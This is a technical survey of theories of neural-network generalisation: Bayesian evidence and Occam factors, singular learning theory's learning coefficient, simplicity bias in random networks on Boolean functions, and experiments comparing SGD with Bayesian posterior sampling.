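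A hypothesis can have high evidence and still be improbable. For example, someone who has already seen the data can write down a hypothesis that predicts exactly that data set, and that hypothesis will have enormous evidence. MacKay argues that it belongs to a huge class of similar hypotheses, each of which deserves a tiny prior probability.

### The Laplace approximation

Let L(w) be the average loss over n training examples. With cross-entropy loss, e^(−nL(w)) is the probability that a network with parameters w gives to all the training labels, so

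P(S) = ∫ e^(−nL(w)) p(w) dw.

Near a minimum w\*, the loss is approximately L(w\*) + ½(w − w\*)ᵀH(w − w\*), where H is the Hessian. If n is large, nearly all of the integral comes from close to w\*, where the prior density is almost constant, so we can replace p(w) with p(w\*). The remaining integral is Gaussian and equals (2π/n)^(d/2)/√(det H) for d parameters. Taking logarithms gives the Laplace approximation:

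−ln P(S) ≈ nL(w\*) − ln p(w\*) + (d/2) ln(n/2π) + ½ ln det H.

The term (d/2) ln(n/2π) is proportional to the parameter count d. The term ½ ln det H is half the sum of the logarithms of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so it measures sharpness. Together with the prior density, these two terms form the Occam factor.

For example, a model with one parameter, a standard normal prior, a best value of 0, a curvature of 1 and 100 examples has an Occam factor of 0.1. Adding a second parameter of the same kind lowers the factor to 0.01, and so does raising the curvature of the original parameter to 100.

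The prior density accounts for each weight's range, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's bit count omits. If we change a parameter's units so that its values are ten times as large, its curvature falls by a factor of 100 and ½ ln det H falls by ln 10. But the prior now covers ten times the range, so −ln p(w\*) rises by ln 10 and the sum of the two terms stays the same.

As n grows, only two parts of the approximation keep growing: nL(w\*) and (d/2) ln n. Their sum is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which statisticians usually double. Lower is better, and the score does not depend on sharpness. The small Inception network on CIFAR-10 has 1.6 million parameters, so (d/2) ln n is about 8.9 million. A model with no parameters that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a total loss of 50,000 × ln 10, or about 115,000. BIC therefore ranks uniform guessing far above a network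 that generalises well.

That verdict is wrong because the derivation doesn't apply. Rescaling a hidden ReLU unit leaves the loss unchanged, so every such unit adds a direction of zero curvature. A single zero eigenvalue makes det H zero and the approximate evidence infinite, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Most of the zero eigenvalues arise because the Hessian has limited rank. Under squared loss, the Hessian of a network that fits its data exactly has rank at most equal to the number of training outputs, which is 500,000 for CIFAR-10. The small Inception would therefore have at least 1.1 million zero eigenvalues.

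### Evidence and batch size

One remedy is to leave the flat directions out. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) uses a Gaussian prior, which is equivalent to weight decay of some strength z. The paper adds ½ ln(h_i/z) to the total regularised loss for each eigenvalue h_i ≥ z of that loss's Hessian, so directions that the data don't constrain add no penalty.

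They first applied this to logistic regression, a linear classifier, with 785 parameters and 800 MNIST images of zeros and ones. Like the deep networks in the random-label experiment, it memorised random labels but generalised well from true ones. The evidence, computed from the training images alone, distinguished the two cases. With random labels, it was lower than the evidence for pure guessing at every strength of weight decay. With true labels, it exceeded the evidence for guessing once weight decay was strong enough, and it was highest at the strength that gave the lowest test loss.

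Smith and Le then used Bayesian evidence to refine Keskar and colleagues' explanation for the lower accuracy of large batches. The evidence for a minimum depends on both its depth and its breadth, so Smith and Le expected an intermediate amount of gradient noise to work best. They showed that the noise scale is about ηn/B, where η is the learning rate, n the number of training examples and B the batch size. If one noise scale is best, the best batch size should be proportional to ηn.

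The test network had 800 hidden units and trained on 1,000 MNIST images. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. This best batch size rose in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, and to the number of training examples once there were at least about 20,000.

These results are good support for the claim that the noise scale matters, but much weaker support for the claim that noise helps SGD find minima with high Bayesian evidence, because Smith and Le did not compute the evidence of any neural network. SGD would visit minima in proportion to their evidence if its noise had the right strength and were equal in all directions and constant throughout training, but real SGD noise varies with direction and over time. Some changes of coordinates also alter the approximate evidence, as Smith and Le note, although they leave the exact evidence unchanged.

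### Counting the directions that the data determine

MacKay also derived a count of how many parameters the data determine. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived it for deep networks under the name effective dimensionality:

N_eff = Σ h_i/(h_i + z).

An eigenvalue far above z adds about 1, and one far below z adds almost nothing. With z = 1, eigenvalues of 100, 10 and 0.01 give a total of 1.91, so the data determine about two of the three directions.

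Maddox and colleagues moved the weights of a 2,181-parameter classifier by half the length of the weight vector along the 500 flattest directions, and the classifier still gave every point the same label. Moving them a hundredth as far along the three steepest directions substantially changed the boundary between the classes.

They also trained networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100 and kept those with a training loss below 0.1. The table gives correlations with the generalisation gap.

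| Measure | ResNet-18, varying width | Convolutional networks, varying width and depth |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimensionality | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| PAC-Bayes sharpness | −0.86 | −0.89 |
| PAC-Bayes sharpness relative to weight size | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Path norm | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Logarithm of path norm | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Past the peak of double descent, wider networks had more parameters but a lower effective dimensionality, and they generalised better. This fits the Bayesian account well, and many other measures did badly when depth and width varied. However, the logarithm of the path norm did about as well as effective dimensionality, without the same theoretical basis. Maddox and colleagues introduced the logarithm after finding that the ordinary path norm barely distinguished between large models. They also computed only the 100 largest eigenvalues for the ResNets, so the effective dimensionality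 could not exceed 100 however many directions the data determined.

Effective dimensionality also changes under rescaling, as Maddox and colleagues acknowledge. For the two-weight network abx with z = 1, it is 0.67 at (1, 1) and 0.99 at (10, 0.1), although the function is the same. Takeuchi's information criterion, a related measure built from the Fisher information and the variability of gradients, succeeds in a narrower range of cases. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) reports that it correlates highly with the generalisation gap when networks have many parameters per training example. Such networks are close to the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, in which a network behaves almost like a linear model during training. But for four types of small network on a reduced version of MNIST, the overall rank correlations ran from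 −0.44 to 0.24.

### When a minimum is not a bowl

Leaving out directions with zero curvature is safe if the loss is constant along them, but the loss may instead rise more slowly than a parabola. For example, the function a²b² has a minimum at the origin, where all its second derivatives are zero. A formula that leaves out zero-curvature directions therefore gives an Occam factor of 1 for any number of examples. If a²b² is the average loss and the prior is standard normal, the true Occam factor for 10,000 examples is about 0.03.

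The volume of low-loss parameters shows the difference from an ordinary bowl. The table gives the area where each function is below a threshold t, with a and b between −1 and 1.

| t | Area where a² + b² < t | Area where a²b² < t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.03 |

Each time t shrinks by a factor of 100, so does the area for the bowl. The other area shrinks only by a factor of 6 or 7, because it includes long arms along both axes.

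The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models with minima like this. Its central result on volume is that, for small t, the prior mass of parameters whose expected loss is within t of the minimum is approximately

V(t) ≈ c t^λ (ln 1/t)^(q − 1),

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and q is a positive whole number. A bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2 and q = 1, so half the parameter count is a special case. For a²b², λ is ½ and q is 2. The network abx also has λ = ½, because the mass of its low-loss strip is proportional to the strip's width, which is proportional to √t.

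The learning coefficient replaces d/2 in the evidence. Parameters whose average loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute little to the integral for P(S), so the Occam factor is roughly V(1/n). Taking logarithms,

−ln P(S) ≈ nL(w\*) + λ ln n,

with a smaller correction of order ln ln n when q is above 1. For the small Inception on CIFAR-10, a perfect fit would beat blind guessing on this criterion if λ were below about 10,600, roughly 1% of d/2.

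Murfet, Wei and colleagues argue in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) that this is the right way to count a network's effective parameters. Unlike d, λ depends on the data as well as the architecture. It also stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Watanabe proved that if the model can represent the truth, averaging predictions over the whole posterior gives an expected error of about λ/n. Error here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones.

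Murfet and colleagues estimated λ for a ReLU network with 21 parameters, for which d/2 is 10.5. They got 0.53, 0.54 and 0.56 for three target functions of increasing complexity. Subtracting only the directions in which the loss is exactly constant would have given 8 for the most complex target, so the loss must be far from bowl-shaped in the remaining directions. The estimates increase with complexity, as predicted, but the increase is only about as large as most of their standard deviations.

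They also criticise Smith and Le for using the Laplace approximation and Maddox and colleagues for using Hessian eigenvalues, since both methods assume bowl-shaped minima. In their tests on small networks, the Laplace approximation predicted far worse than sampling from the posterior. But it did badly even when they applied it only to the last layer, where they had expected it to be sound, so degenerate minima can't fully explain its poor predictions.

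The theory has two large gaps when applied to ordinary deep learning. The λ/n result requires averaging over the posterior, and for a single best-fitting network the corresponding constant is generally larger than λ. The result also describes what happens as n grows with the model fixed. In a network with more parameters than examples, the terms the formula drops could easily be larger than λ ln n.

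### Estimating the learning coefficient

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large practical network. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate a local version, which describes how volume scales around one trained network w\*. They draw parameters w from a density proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²), with β = 1/ln n,

where γ sets how strongly the samples stay close to w\*. The estimate is the average rise in loss, multiplied by nβ:

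λ̂ = nβ (average of L(w) − L(w\*)).

The sampler starts at w\* and repeatedly takes small steps down the gradient of the loss on a random batch, with an added pull towards w\* and Gaussian noise.

λ̂ counts directions instead of measuring steepness, as a single direction with curvature h shows. If γ is negligible, the samples have variance 1/(nβh). The average rise in loss is h/2 times this variance, or 1/(2nβ), so the direction adds ½ to λ̂ whatever its curvature. With a larger γ, it adds ½ × h/(h + γ/(nβ)). When the loss is quadratic around the minimum, λ̂ is therefore half the effective dimensionality with z = γ/(nβ). The two measures differ when the loss isn't quadratic, because λ̂ is estimated from samples of the actual loss surface, while effective dimensionality uses only the Hessian, which measures curvature at the minimum.

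Lau and colleagues checked the estimates against known values for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters, even when SGD had found the minimum. In another experiment, rescaling the weights did not change the estimates.

For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the true λ is unknown, so estimates of it are useful mainly for comparing similar networks. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy. All three settings increase SGD noise, which could be a common cause of both, as with sharpness.

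### Links with generalisation and compression

Until recently, the link between the local coefficient and generalisation outside Bayesian averaging was only empirical, according to Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*. They proved that, at any local minimum of the expected loss,

N_eff ≤ rank H ≤ 2λ.

A low λ therefore implies a low effective dimensionality, but the reverse is false. For example, a²b² has rank 0 at the origin, but 2λ is 1. They also bounded the local covering number, which is the number of balls of radius τ needed to cover all the loss functions near the best parameters. Their bound is (1 + C/(τ − ρ))^(2λ) for constants C and ρ and any τ above ρ. It doesn't explicitly include the parameter count, and covering numbers lead to generalisation bounds. But the result applies only near an ideal solution that the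 network can represent, and it doesn't show that training reaches that region.

Grokking offers a more direct test. This is when a network memorises its training data early but begins to generalise abruptly, after much more training. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied it in networks that add numbers modulo p, using hidden units that square their input. Provided that the network is not too wide, a typical solution with K hidden units has

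λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

The network has 3pK parameters, and λ is half that count after subtracting one for each unit's rescaling. With p = 7 and K = 10, λ is 100 and d/2 is 105, so rescaling symmetry alone makes little difference in these networks. λ falls much further if a solution effectively uses fewer units, and would be 40 with four.

Cullen and colleagues interpret grokking as a move from a memorising region with high λ to a generalising one with lower λ. Their estimates of λ, made from training data alone, tracked the onset of generalisation. The theory ranks the two regions but does not predict when SGD will move between them. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that the sampler used to estimate λ needed tuning to be numerically stable.

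The evidence for language models so far concerns compression. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) proved that there is a code for the data about λ ln n longer than the best possible code. They also argued that rounding the weights with a loss increase of at most ε takes about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. They then rounded the weights of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and, for each training checkpoint, found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Over a wide range of checkpoints, this number rose almost linearly with λ̂ (R² = 0.98).

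The agreement is impressive for models of this size, but less direct than it looks. The formula predicts a linear relation between λ and the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels. The fit also left out some checkpoints, and λ̂ rose throughout training, so anything else that changed steadily during training would correlate with it too. The main limitations Urdshals and colleagues name are that λ̂ is sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differs from the true λ.

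This explains test error only if compressibility implies generalisation. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, connect the two for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. They use prequential regret, the extra loss that accumulates when a learner must predict each example before training on it. They prove that its expected value limits the description length of the trained parameters, which gives a high-probability generalisation bound. The regret can be computed from the training record alone, so this approach requires neither the Hessian nor an estimate of λ.

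## Random networks on Boolean functions: a prior that favours simple functions

For a small enough network, one can estimate the prior P(f) by counting how often random weights produce each function f. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* for Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Some functions appeared far more often than others, and the common ones were simple.

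### Counting functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output, for a total of 2,001 parameters. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible settings, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) such strings. The network can express almost all of them. They drew all the weights at random, recorded the 128 outputs, and repeated this up to 10^10 times.

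If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of 2^−128, about 3 × 10^−39, and 10^10 draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. Instead, many functions recurred. Ranked from most to least common, the function in place r had a probability close to

P = 1/(r ln 2^128) = 1/(88.7 r).

This is a form of Zipf's law, and it fitted the data without adjustable constants. It gives the most common function a probability of about 0.011, which is about 4 × 10^36 times the uniform value, and the rarest a probability of about 3 × 10^−41. Most of this range of about 39 orders of magnitude is extrapolation, since 10^10 draws cannot measure probabilities much below 10^−10.

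Replacing Gaussian weights with uniform ones, or changing their variance, had little effect on the curve. The formula does not include the number of parameters. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that once a network can express every function, adding parameters should hardly change P(f).

### Kolmogorov complexity and the simplicity-bias bound

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. A long run of zeros has a short program, but most strings have none much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, although for strings of only 128 bits that constant can matter. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, because it could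 then be used to solve the halting problem, the impossible task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop.

Researchers therefore use a computable stand-in, usually based on Lempel–Ziv compression. They list a function's outputs in the numerical order of its inputs, read the string from one end, and cut it into words, each the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. If a string of length n has N words read forwards and N′ read backwards, its complexity is

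K = log₂(n) × (N + N′)/2,

except that a constant string has K = log₂(n). For 128 outputs, log₂(n) is 7. The constant functions therefore have K = 7, and the alternating string 0101…, which has three words in each direction, has K = 21. Among 10^8 random strings, the highest value was 179. Writing out any of these strings in full takes only 128 bits, so the measure exaggerates complexity at the top of its range. It can also mistake the digits of π for a complex string, although a short program generates them. Valle Pérez and colleagues found the same pattern with other measures, including the size of the smallest logical expression for the function.

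The simplicity-bias bound relates this measure to the prior:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) − b),

where a and b depend on the network and the complexity measure but not on f. If a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability that a function can have.

Random networks favour simple functions because any common function has a short description. Suppose a short program can specify the network. The program can then run through all the weight settings (rounded to finite precision), tally how often each function appears, and give more common functions shorter code words, as Morse code does for letters. The code word for f needs about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, so the function's complexity K(f) cannot exceed that by much more than the length of the program.

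The argument requires many functions, many more weight settings than functions, and a network that is much simpler to describe than a typical function. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) notes that without the last condition, the link between probability and complexity could disappear, because a sufficiently complicated map can make any output common. The proof also covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues acknowledge in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) that nobody fully understands why the bound works so well with computable measures of complexity on small systems.

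The bound does not imply that a network has any bias, since a uniform prior also satisfies it. It also sets no minimum probability, so a simple function can be rare. With five inputs, for example, the string 0011 repeated eight times represents the function that copies the fourth input. The string 1001 repeated eight times represents a function nearly as easy to describe, which outputs 1 when the fourth and fifth inputs are equal. Yet Mingard and colleagues never saw the second function in 10^8 random draws, and networks trained on half of its inputs did not generalise well.

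Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2019), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, showed that such exceptions have little total probability under the prior. If a function is Δ bits less probable than the bound allows, every weight setting that produces it must be compressible by about Δ bits. Few settings are, so all the functions at least Δ bits below the bound have a combined probability of at most about 2^(1 − Δ), up to an unknown constant factor. For Δ = 10, that is about 0.2%. A random draw will therefore usually produce a function whose probability is near the bound, but this does not help if the function one wants to learn is an exception.

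### Is the bias only towards constant answers?

Much of the bias is towards functions that give nearly the same output for every input. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved this for the perceptron, a network with no hidden layer that outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs is positive. Let t be the number of inputs for which it outputs 1. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of its size and of the other weights' signs, then for seven-bit inputs t is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 127. The function that always outputs 0 therefore has probability 1/128. The seven functions with t = 1 have a combined probability of 1/128, as do the far more numerous functions with t = 64.

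The proof fixes the sizes of the weights, then chooses their signs. With two inputs and weights of size 1 and 2, the signs ++, −+, +− and −− give t = 3, 2, 1 and 0. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues showed that for any number of inputs, every choice of signs gives a different t. The choices are equally likely, so the values of t are too. They also proved that adding ReLU layers to very wide networks makes unbalanced outputs even more likely.

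This preference does little to explain good predictions when two classes are equally common, because a constant answer is then wrong half the time. But there is also a bias among balanced functions. Of the perceptron functions with t = 64, the alternating string 0101… was much more common than average. This bias was weaker for uniform weights than for Gaussian ones, although t had the same distribution for both. Valle Pérez and colleagues also trained networks on target functions with exactly 64 ones. The test error still varied considerably and rose with the target's complexity, so the balance of outputs cannot be the whole explanation.

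### Ordered and chaotic networks

These experiments show that networks have a simplicity bias and generalise better on simple targets, but some other property could be responsible for the good generalisation. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the published version of their 2023 paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this by varying the strength of the bias. They changed σ_w, the standard deviation of the random starting weights, in networks with ten hidden layers of 40 units and the S-shaped activation function tanh.

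A deep tanh network with small σ_w is in the ordered regime, where different inputs produce increasingly similar activations from layer to layer. With large σ_w, the network enters the chaotic regime, where even similar inputs end up with weakly related outputs. In the limit of infinite depth, width and σ_w, the outputs for different inputs behave like independent coin tosses, so every function on m inputs has the same probability, 2^−m, and there is no simplicity bias.

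For infinitely deep networks, the transition is at σ_w = 1. A referee asked where it was in the experiments, and the authors replied in the article's *Peer Review File* that with ten layers the change is gradual and becomes noticeable at about σ_w = 1.5, and that in deeper networks it would happen closer to 1.

At σ_w = 1, the prior is almost the same as that of a ReLU network. At σ_w = 8, the bias towards simple functions is weaker, but the simplest functions are still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. Even so, a random draw is overwhelmingly likely to give a complex function, because there are so many of them.

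The number of strings with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each function is proportional to 2^(−αK), the total probability of all functions with complexity K is

P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1 − α)K).

If α = 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity has the same total probability. If α = 0.9, a 20-bit function is about 5 × 10^21 times as probable as a 100-bit function. But there are about 10^24 times as many 100-bit functions, so together they are 256 times as probable as all the 20-bit functions. This is why Mingard, Rees and colleagues claim that a network needs a simplicity bias of a particular strength, not just any simplicity bias. In their measurements, P(K) was nearly flat at σ_w = 1 and rose steeply with K at σ_w = 8.

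The target function's prior mass determines roughly how many examples are needed to learn it. A function unrelated to the target matches m binary labels by chance with a probability of about 2^−m, so after m examples the unrelated functions that still fit have a total prior mass of about 2^−m. The target outweighs them once 2^−m falls below its own prior mass. If the target is a constant function with a prior mass of 0.011, the top value from Zipf's law, this takes about seven examples. At σ_w = 8, the constant function's prior mass is about 10^25 × 3 × 10^−39 = 3 × 10^−14, so it takes about 45.

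### Test error and the complexity of the target

Mingard, Rees and colleagues trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it fitted them all, then tested it on the other 64. They did this from 1,000 random starting points for each target. For comparison, choosing uniformly at random among the functions that fit the training data would give a test error of 50%.

On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 1 had much lower error than those with σ_w = 8. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both did badly. The networks with σ_w = 1 usually learned functions simpler than the target, while those with σ_w = 8 usually learned more complex ones. In a related experiment with 100 training inputs and 10,000 sampled solutions, all the solutions for σ_w = 1 had a complexity of about 70 or less, and all those for σ_w = 8 had a complexity of about 70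 or more.

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a bias that helps on some targets must hurt on others. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks on truly random functions, the networks did no better on the test set than random guessing. Networks can also do badly on functions that are easy to describe, such as parity, which depends on whether the number of ones in the input is even or odd. Changing any single input therefore changes the answer. With five inputs and 16 training examples, networks trained on parity did worse than guessing. With seven inputs and 100 examples, they generalised well on both parity and the repeated string 1001, so enough data can overcome an unfavourable prior.

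### Predicting what training will find

Changing σ_w changes the starting point of training as well as the prior, so the poor results at σ_w = 8 might be due to the optimiser. Mingard, Rees and colleagues therefore predicted the results of training from the prior and the data alone. Averaging Bayes' rule over training sets of size m gives

average P(f|S) ≈ P(f) (1 − ε(f))^m / average P(S),

where ε(f) is the fraction of all 128 inputs that f labels wrongly. The factor (1 − ε(f))^m, familiar from the weighted Occam bound, depends on the target but not on the network.

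There are too many functions to apply this formula to each one, so they grouped functions by complexity. For each complexity K, they multiplied P(K), measured from random networks, by the average of (1 − ε)^m over the five functions of that complexity with the lowest error. This gave a predicted distribution of complexities, which they compared with the complexities of the functions found by a variant of SGD that concentrates on the examples the network gets wrong.

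The predictions matched the main features of the results for both values of σ_w, and for different targets and training-set sizes. Using only the best function or the best 50, instead of the best five, made little difference. With squared loss, a nearly exact Bayesian calculation, based on a network with layers 16,384 units wide, gave similar distributions. The agreement is good evidence that the prior accounts for most of the difference between the two kinds of network, since the predictions use no information about the optimiser.

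But the method is crude. The factor (1 − ε)^m assumes that the same example can be drawn more than once. For a function that is wrong on one of the 128 inputs, it gives a 61% chance of fitting 64 training examples. The true chance is 50%, because the training set contains half of the inputs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues also have no theoretical justification for using only the functions with the lowest error. The first version of their paper compared the distributions only by eye, and they added statistical tests after a referee asked twice.

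Two distributions of complexity can also agree even when the probabilities of individual functions differ. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared those probabilities for one target of complexity 84. They trained on 118 of the 128 inputs, which left 1,024 functions that fitted the data. Training found each function with a frequency close to its Bayesian probability, which they calculated by treating the network as infinitely wide. Plain SGD often failed to fit the training data, so they used Adam and the same SGD variant. The agreement was much worse when they lowered the standard deviations in the Bayesian calculation from 10 to 1, so it depended partly on their choice of setting. Testing whether training also follows P(f) on image data requires separate experiments.

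### From seven inputs to images

One referee considered the seven-input setting extremely unrealistic and never accepted the paper. The authors replied that a simplified model is useful if it keeps the problem it is meant to explain, as the Ising model does for magnetism. Their small network can fit the training data in 2^64 ways, nearly all of which generalise badly, so it has the same problem as larger overparameterised networks. They also added an experiment with 128 binary inputs, in which an ordinary network generalised on simple functions but not complex ones, and networks with slightly larger σ_w did not generalise at all.

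Image data gave similar results. Mingard, Rees and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Test error increased with σ_w and with depth, both of which push a network further into the chaotic regime. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the fraction of inputs that have a close neighbour with a different predicted label. Random networks with larger σ_w were more likely to have a high ratio. When some training labels were random, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of small σ_w shrank. But they could not calculate the likelihood for images, so they could not test the full Bayesian prediction on them.

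The choice of activation function limits the evidence further. Increasing σ_w barely changes the prior of a ReLU network, so the main experiment works only with functions such as tanh, and few practitioners would use tanh networks with σ_w = 8. In reply to another referee, the authors reported that ReLU networks trained with cross-entropy loss still did well at large σ_w, as the theory predicts, but those trained with squared loss did worse. Something other than the prior must have caused this, since the prior had hardly changed. The authors attribute it to squared loss requiring outputs of a particular size, which makes the scale of the last layer's weights more important.

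This referee also argued that theorists already understand generalisation in very wide networks, which are equivalent to kernel methods. These methods predict by comparing new inputs with the training examples, and their error is low when the target is a combination of a few patterns that the kernel favours. The authors replied that this theory can calculate the error but does not explain why real targets match the kernel. That is a fair reply, but their own account similarly does not explain why real data should be simple.

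### When the data are not simple

*Solomonoff induction* (2026) objects to the Bayesian account on philosophical grounds. Any method of prediction favours functions with short descriptions in *some* language, so in that sense every method has a simplicity bias. As with compression bounds, one still has to ask what the prior assumes about the data. Researchers can at least use Lempel–Ziv complexity to test whether a network favours simple functions, because they choose that measure without reference to the network. Some independent evidence also suggests that image data are simple. Mingard and colleagues cite estimates that MNIST images vary in only about 15 effective dimensions out of 784, and CIFAR-10 images in about 35 out of 3,072.

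Some tasks benefit from a different bias. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes a method that learns activation functions for particular tasks. For image classification, the best ones were almost identical to ReLU and a smooth variant of it. For tabular data, regression and tasks that involve grokking, activation functions that favoured more complex functions did better.

They also did better when the training data contained shortcuts, simple cues that predict the training labels but fail elsewhere. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains when a network will use a shortcut by treating learning as compression, which minimises the number of bits needed to describe the function plus the number needed to correct its predictions. A more complex feature takes more bits to describe, so using it reduces the total only when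 there are enough examples for its better predictions to save more bits than the description adds. More data can therefore make a network drop a simple shortcut, but can also lead it to adopt a complex cue that is just as unreliable. In a partly artificial benchmark, networks changed features in the order the theory predicts.

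## Drawing weights at random: does training merely follow volume?

The prior P(f) describes untrained networks. It helps explain why trained networks generalise, but only if training finds functions roughly in proportion to their prior mass, which the definition of SGD doesn't guarantee. SGD's chance of reaching f depends on how many starting points lead to f, which need not match how many parameter settings compute f. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the two roughly matched for one Boolean target. The match is harder to test on images and text, because almost no random setting of the weights fits thousands of examples.

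### How often SGD finds each function

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained one network a million times on the same data, from different random starting weights. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and learned to tell even digits from odd ones using 10,000 MNIST images. Each run stopped after the first pass through the data that left no training errors. With 100 test images to label, about 10^30 functions fit the training set. Mingard and colleagues estimated the probability that SGD finds each function by counting how often it appeared.

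To estimate the Bayesian probabilities, they replaced the random network with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A network with random weights approaches a Gaussian process as its hidden layers grow infinitely wide, because each output is a sum of very many small random contributions. The architecture determines the covariances, which describe how closely the outputs for two inputs tend to agree. Conditioning a normal distribution on known values takes only standard algebra, so they didn't need to draw random networks until one fit the data.

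For example, suppose the outputs for a training image and a test image each have mean 0 and variance 1 under the prior, with a correlation of 0.9. If the output for the training image is 1, the output for the test image has mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.44, so it is positive with probability 98%. The probability is 72% with a correlation of 0.5, and 50% with no correlation.

For squared loss, Mingard and colleagues drew a million functions from this posterior by sampling outputs for the test images and keeping only their signs. Cross-entropy loss required a further approximation, which made the estimates for that loss less accurate.

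With squared loss, the probabilities of a common function under SGD and under the Gaussian process usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although functions that fit the training data have an average probability of about 10^−30. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability for both methods. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

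Mingard and colleagues also found clear correlations for pictures of clothing, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere, and for several variants of SGD. In one comparison, they added max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image, to a convolutional network. Test error on the clothing pictures fell from 2.25% to 1.96%, and the lowest-error function became more probable under both the Bayesian calculation and training. This suggests that max-pooling improved predictions at least partly by changing the prior.

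Still, agreement to within a factor of ten is weaker evidence than the comparison with 10^−30 suggests. Errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a function is roughly the product of 100 per-image probabilities. SGD and the Gaussian process will therefore agree if the same images are difficult for both. A factor of ten is also compatible with a large difference in accuracy. If all the images were equally difficult, a learner with 1% error would label all 100 correctly in 37% of runs and one with 3% error would do so in 5%, which is a difference of less than a factor of eight.

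Some of the differences come from the optimiser. Changing the batch size altered how often Adam found each function, and adjusting the learning rate could compensate for this. Mingard and colleagues also tested the neural tangent kernel, which here approximates gradient descent on an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. It missed functions that accounted for 34% of the SGD runs, although its average error was only 1.69%. The Bayesian posterior thus predicted the results of SGD better than this idealised version of gradient descent did. Mingard and colleagues suspect that the infinitely small steps explain the kernel's poorer match.

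SGD matched the posterior more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. However, these networks had wide layers, chosen to stay close to the infinite-width limit, so the results are weaker evidence about narrow networks.

### Guess and check

Random sampling requires no assumption about width. Guess and check draws weights from the prior until the network labels every training example correctly, and keeps that network, which is an exact sample from the posterior. However, this can take a very large number of draws. If each label were an independent coin toss, fitting 16 two-class examples would take about 65,000 draws on average, and fitting 32 would take about 4 billion.

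In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues argued that good generalisation does not depend strongly on the choice of optimiser. With few training examples, they found that guess and check, which draws weights at random until they fit the training data, reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD, as did a search method that never computes a gradient. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that the parameter settings that generalise well fill most of the volume of those that fit the training data, so training need not favour them. This volume includes all the settings that fit, whereas flatness describes the basin around one trained network.

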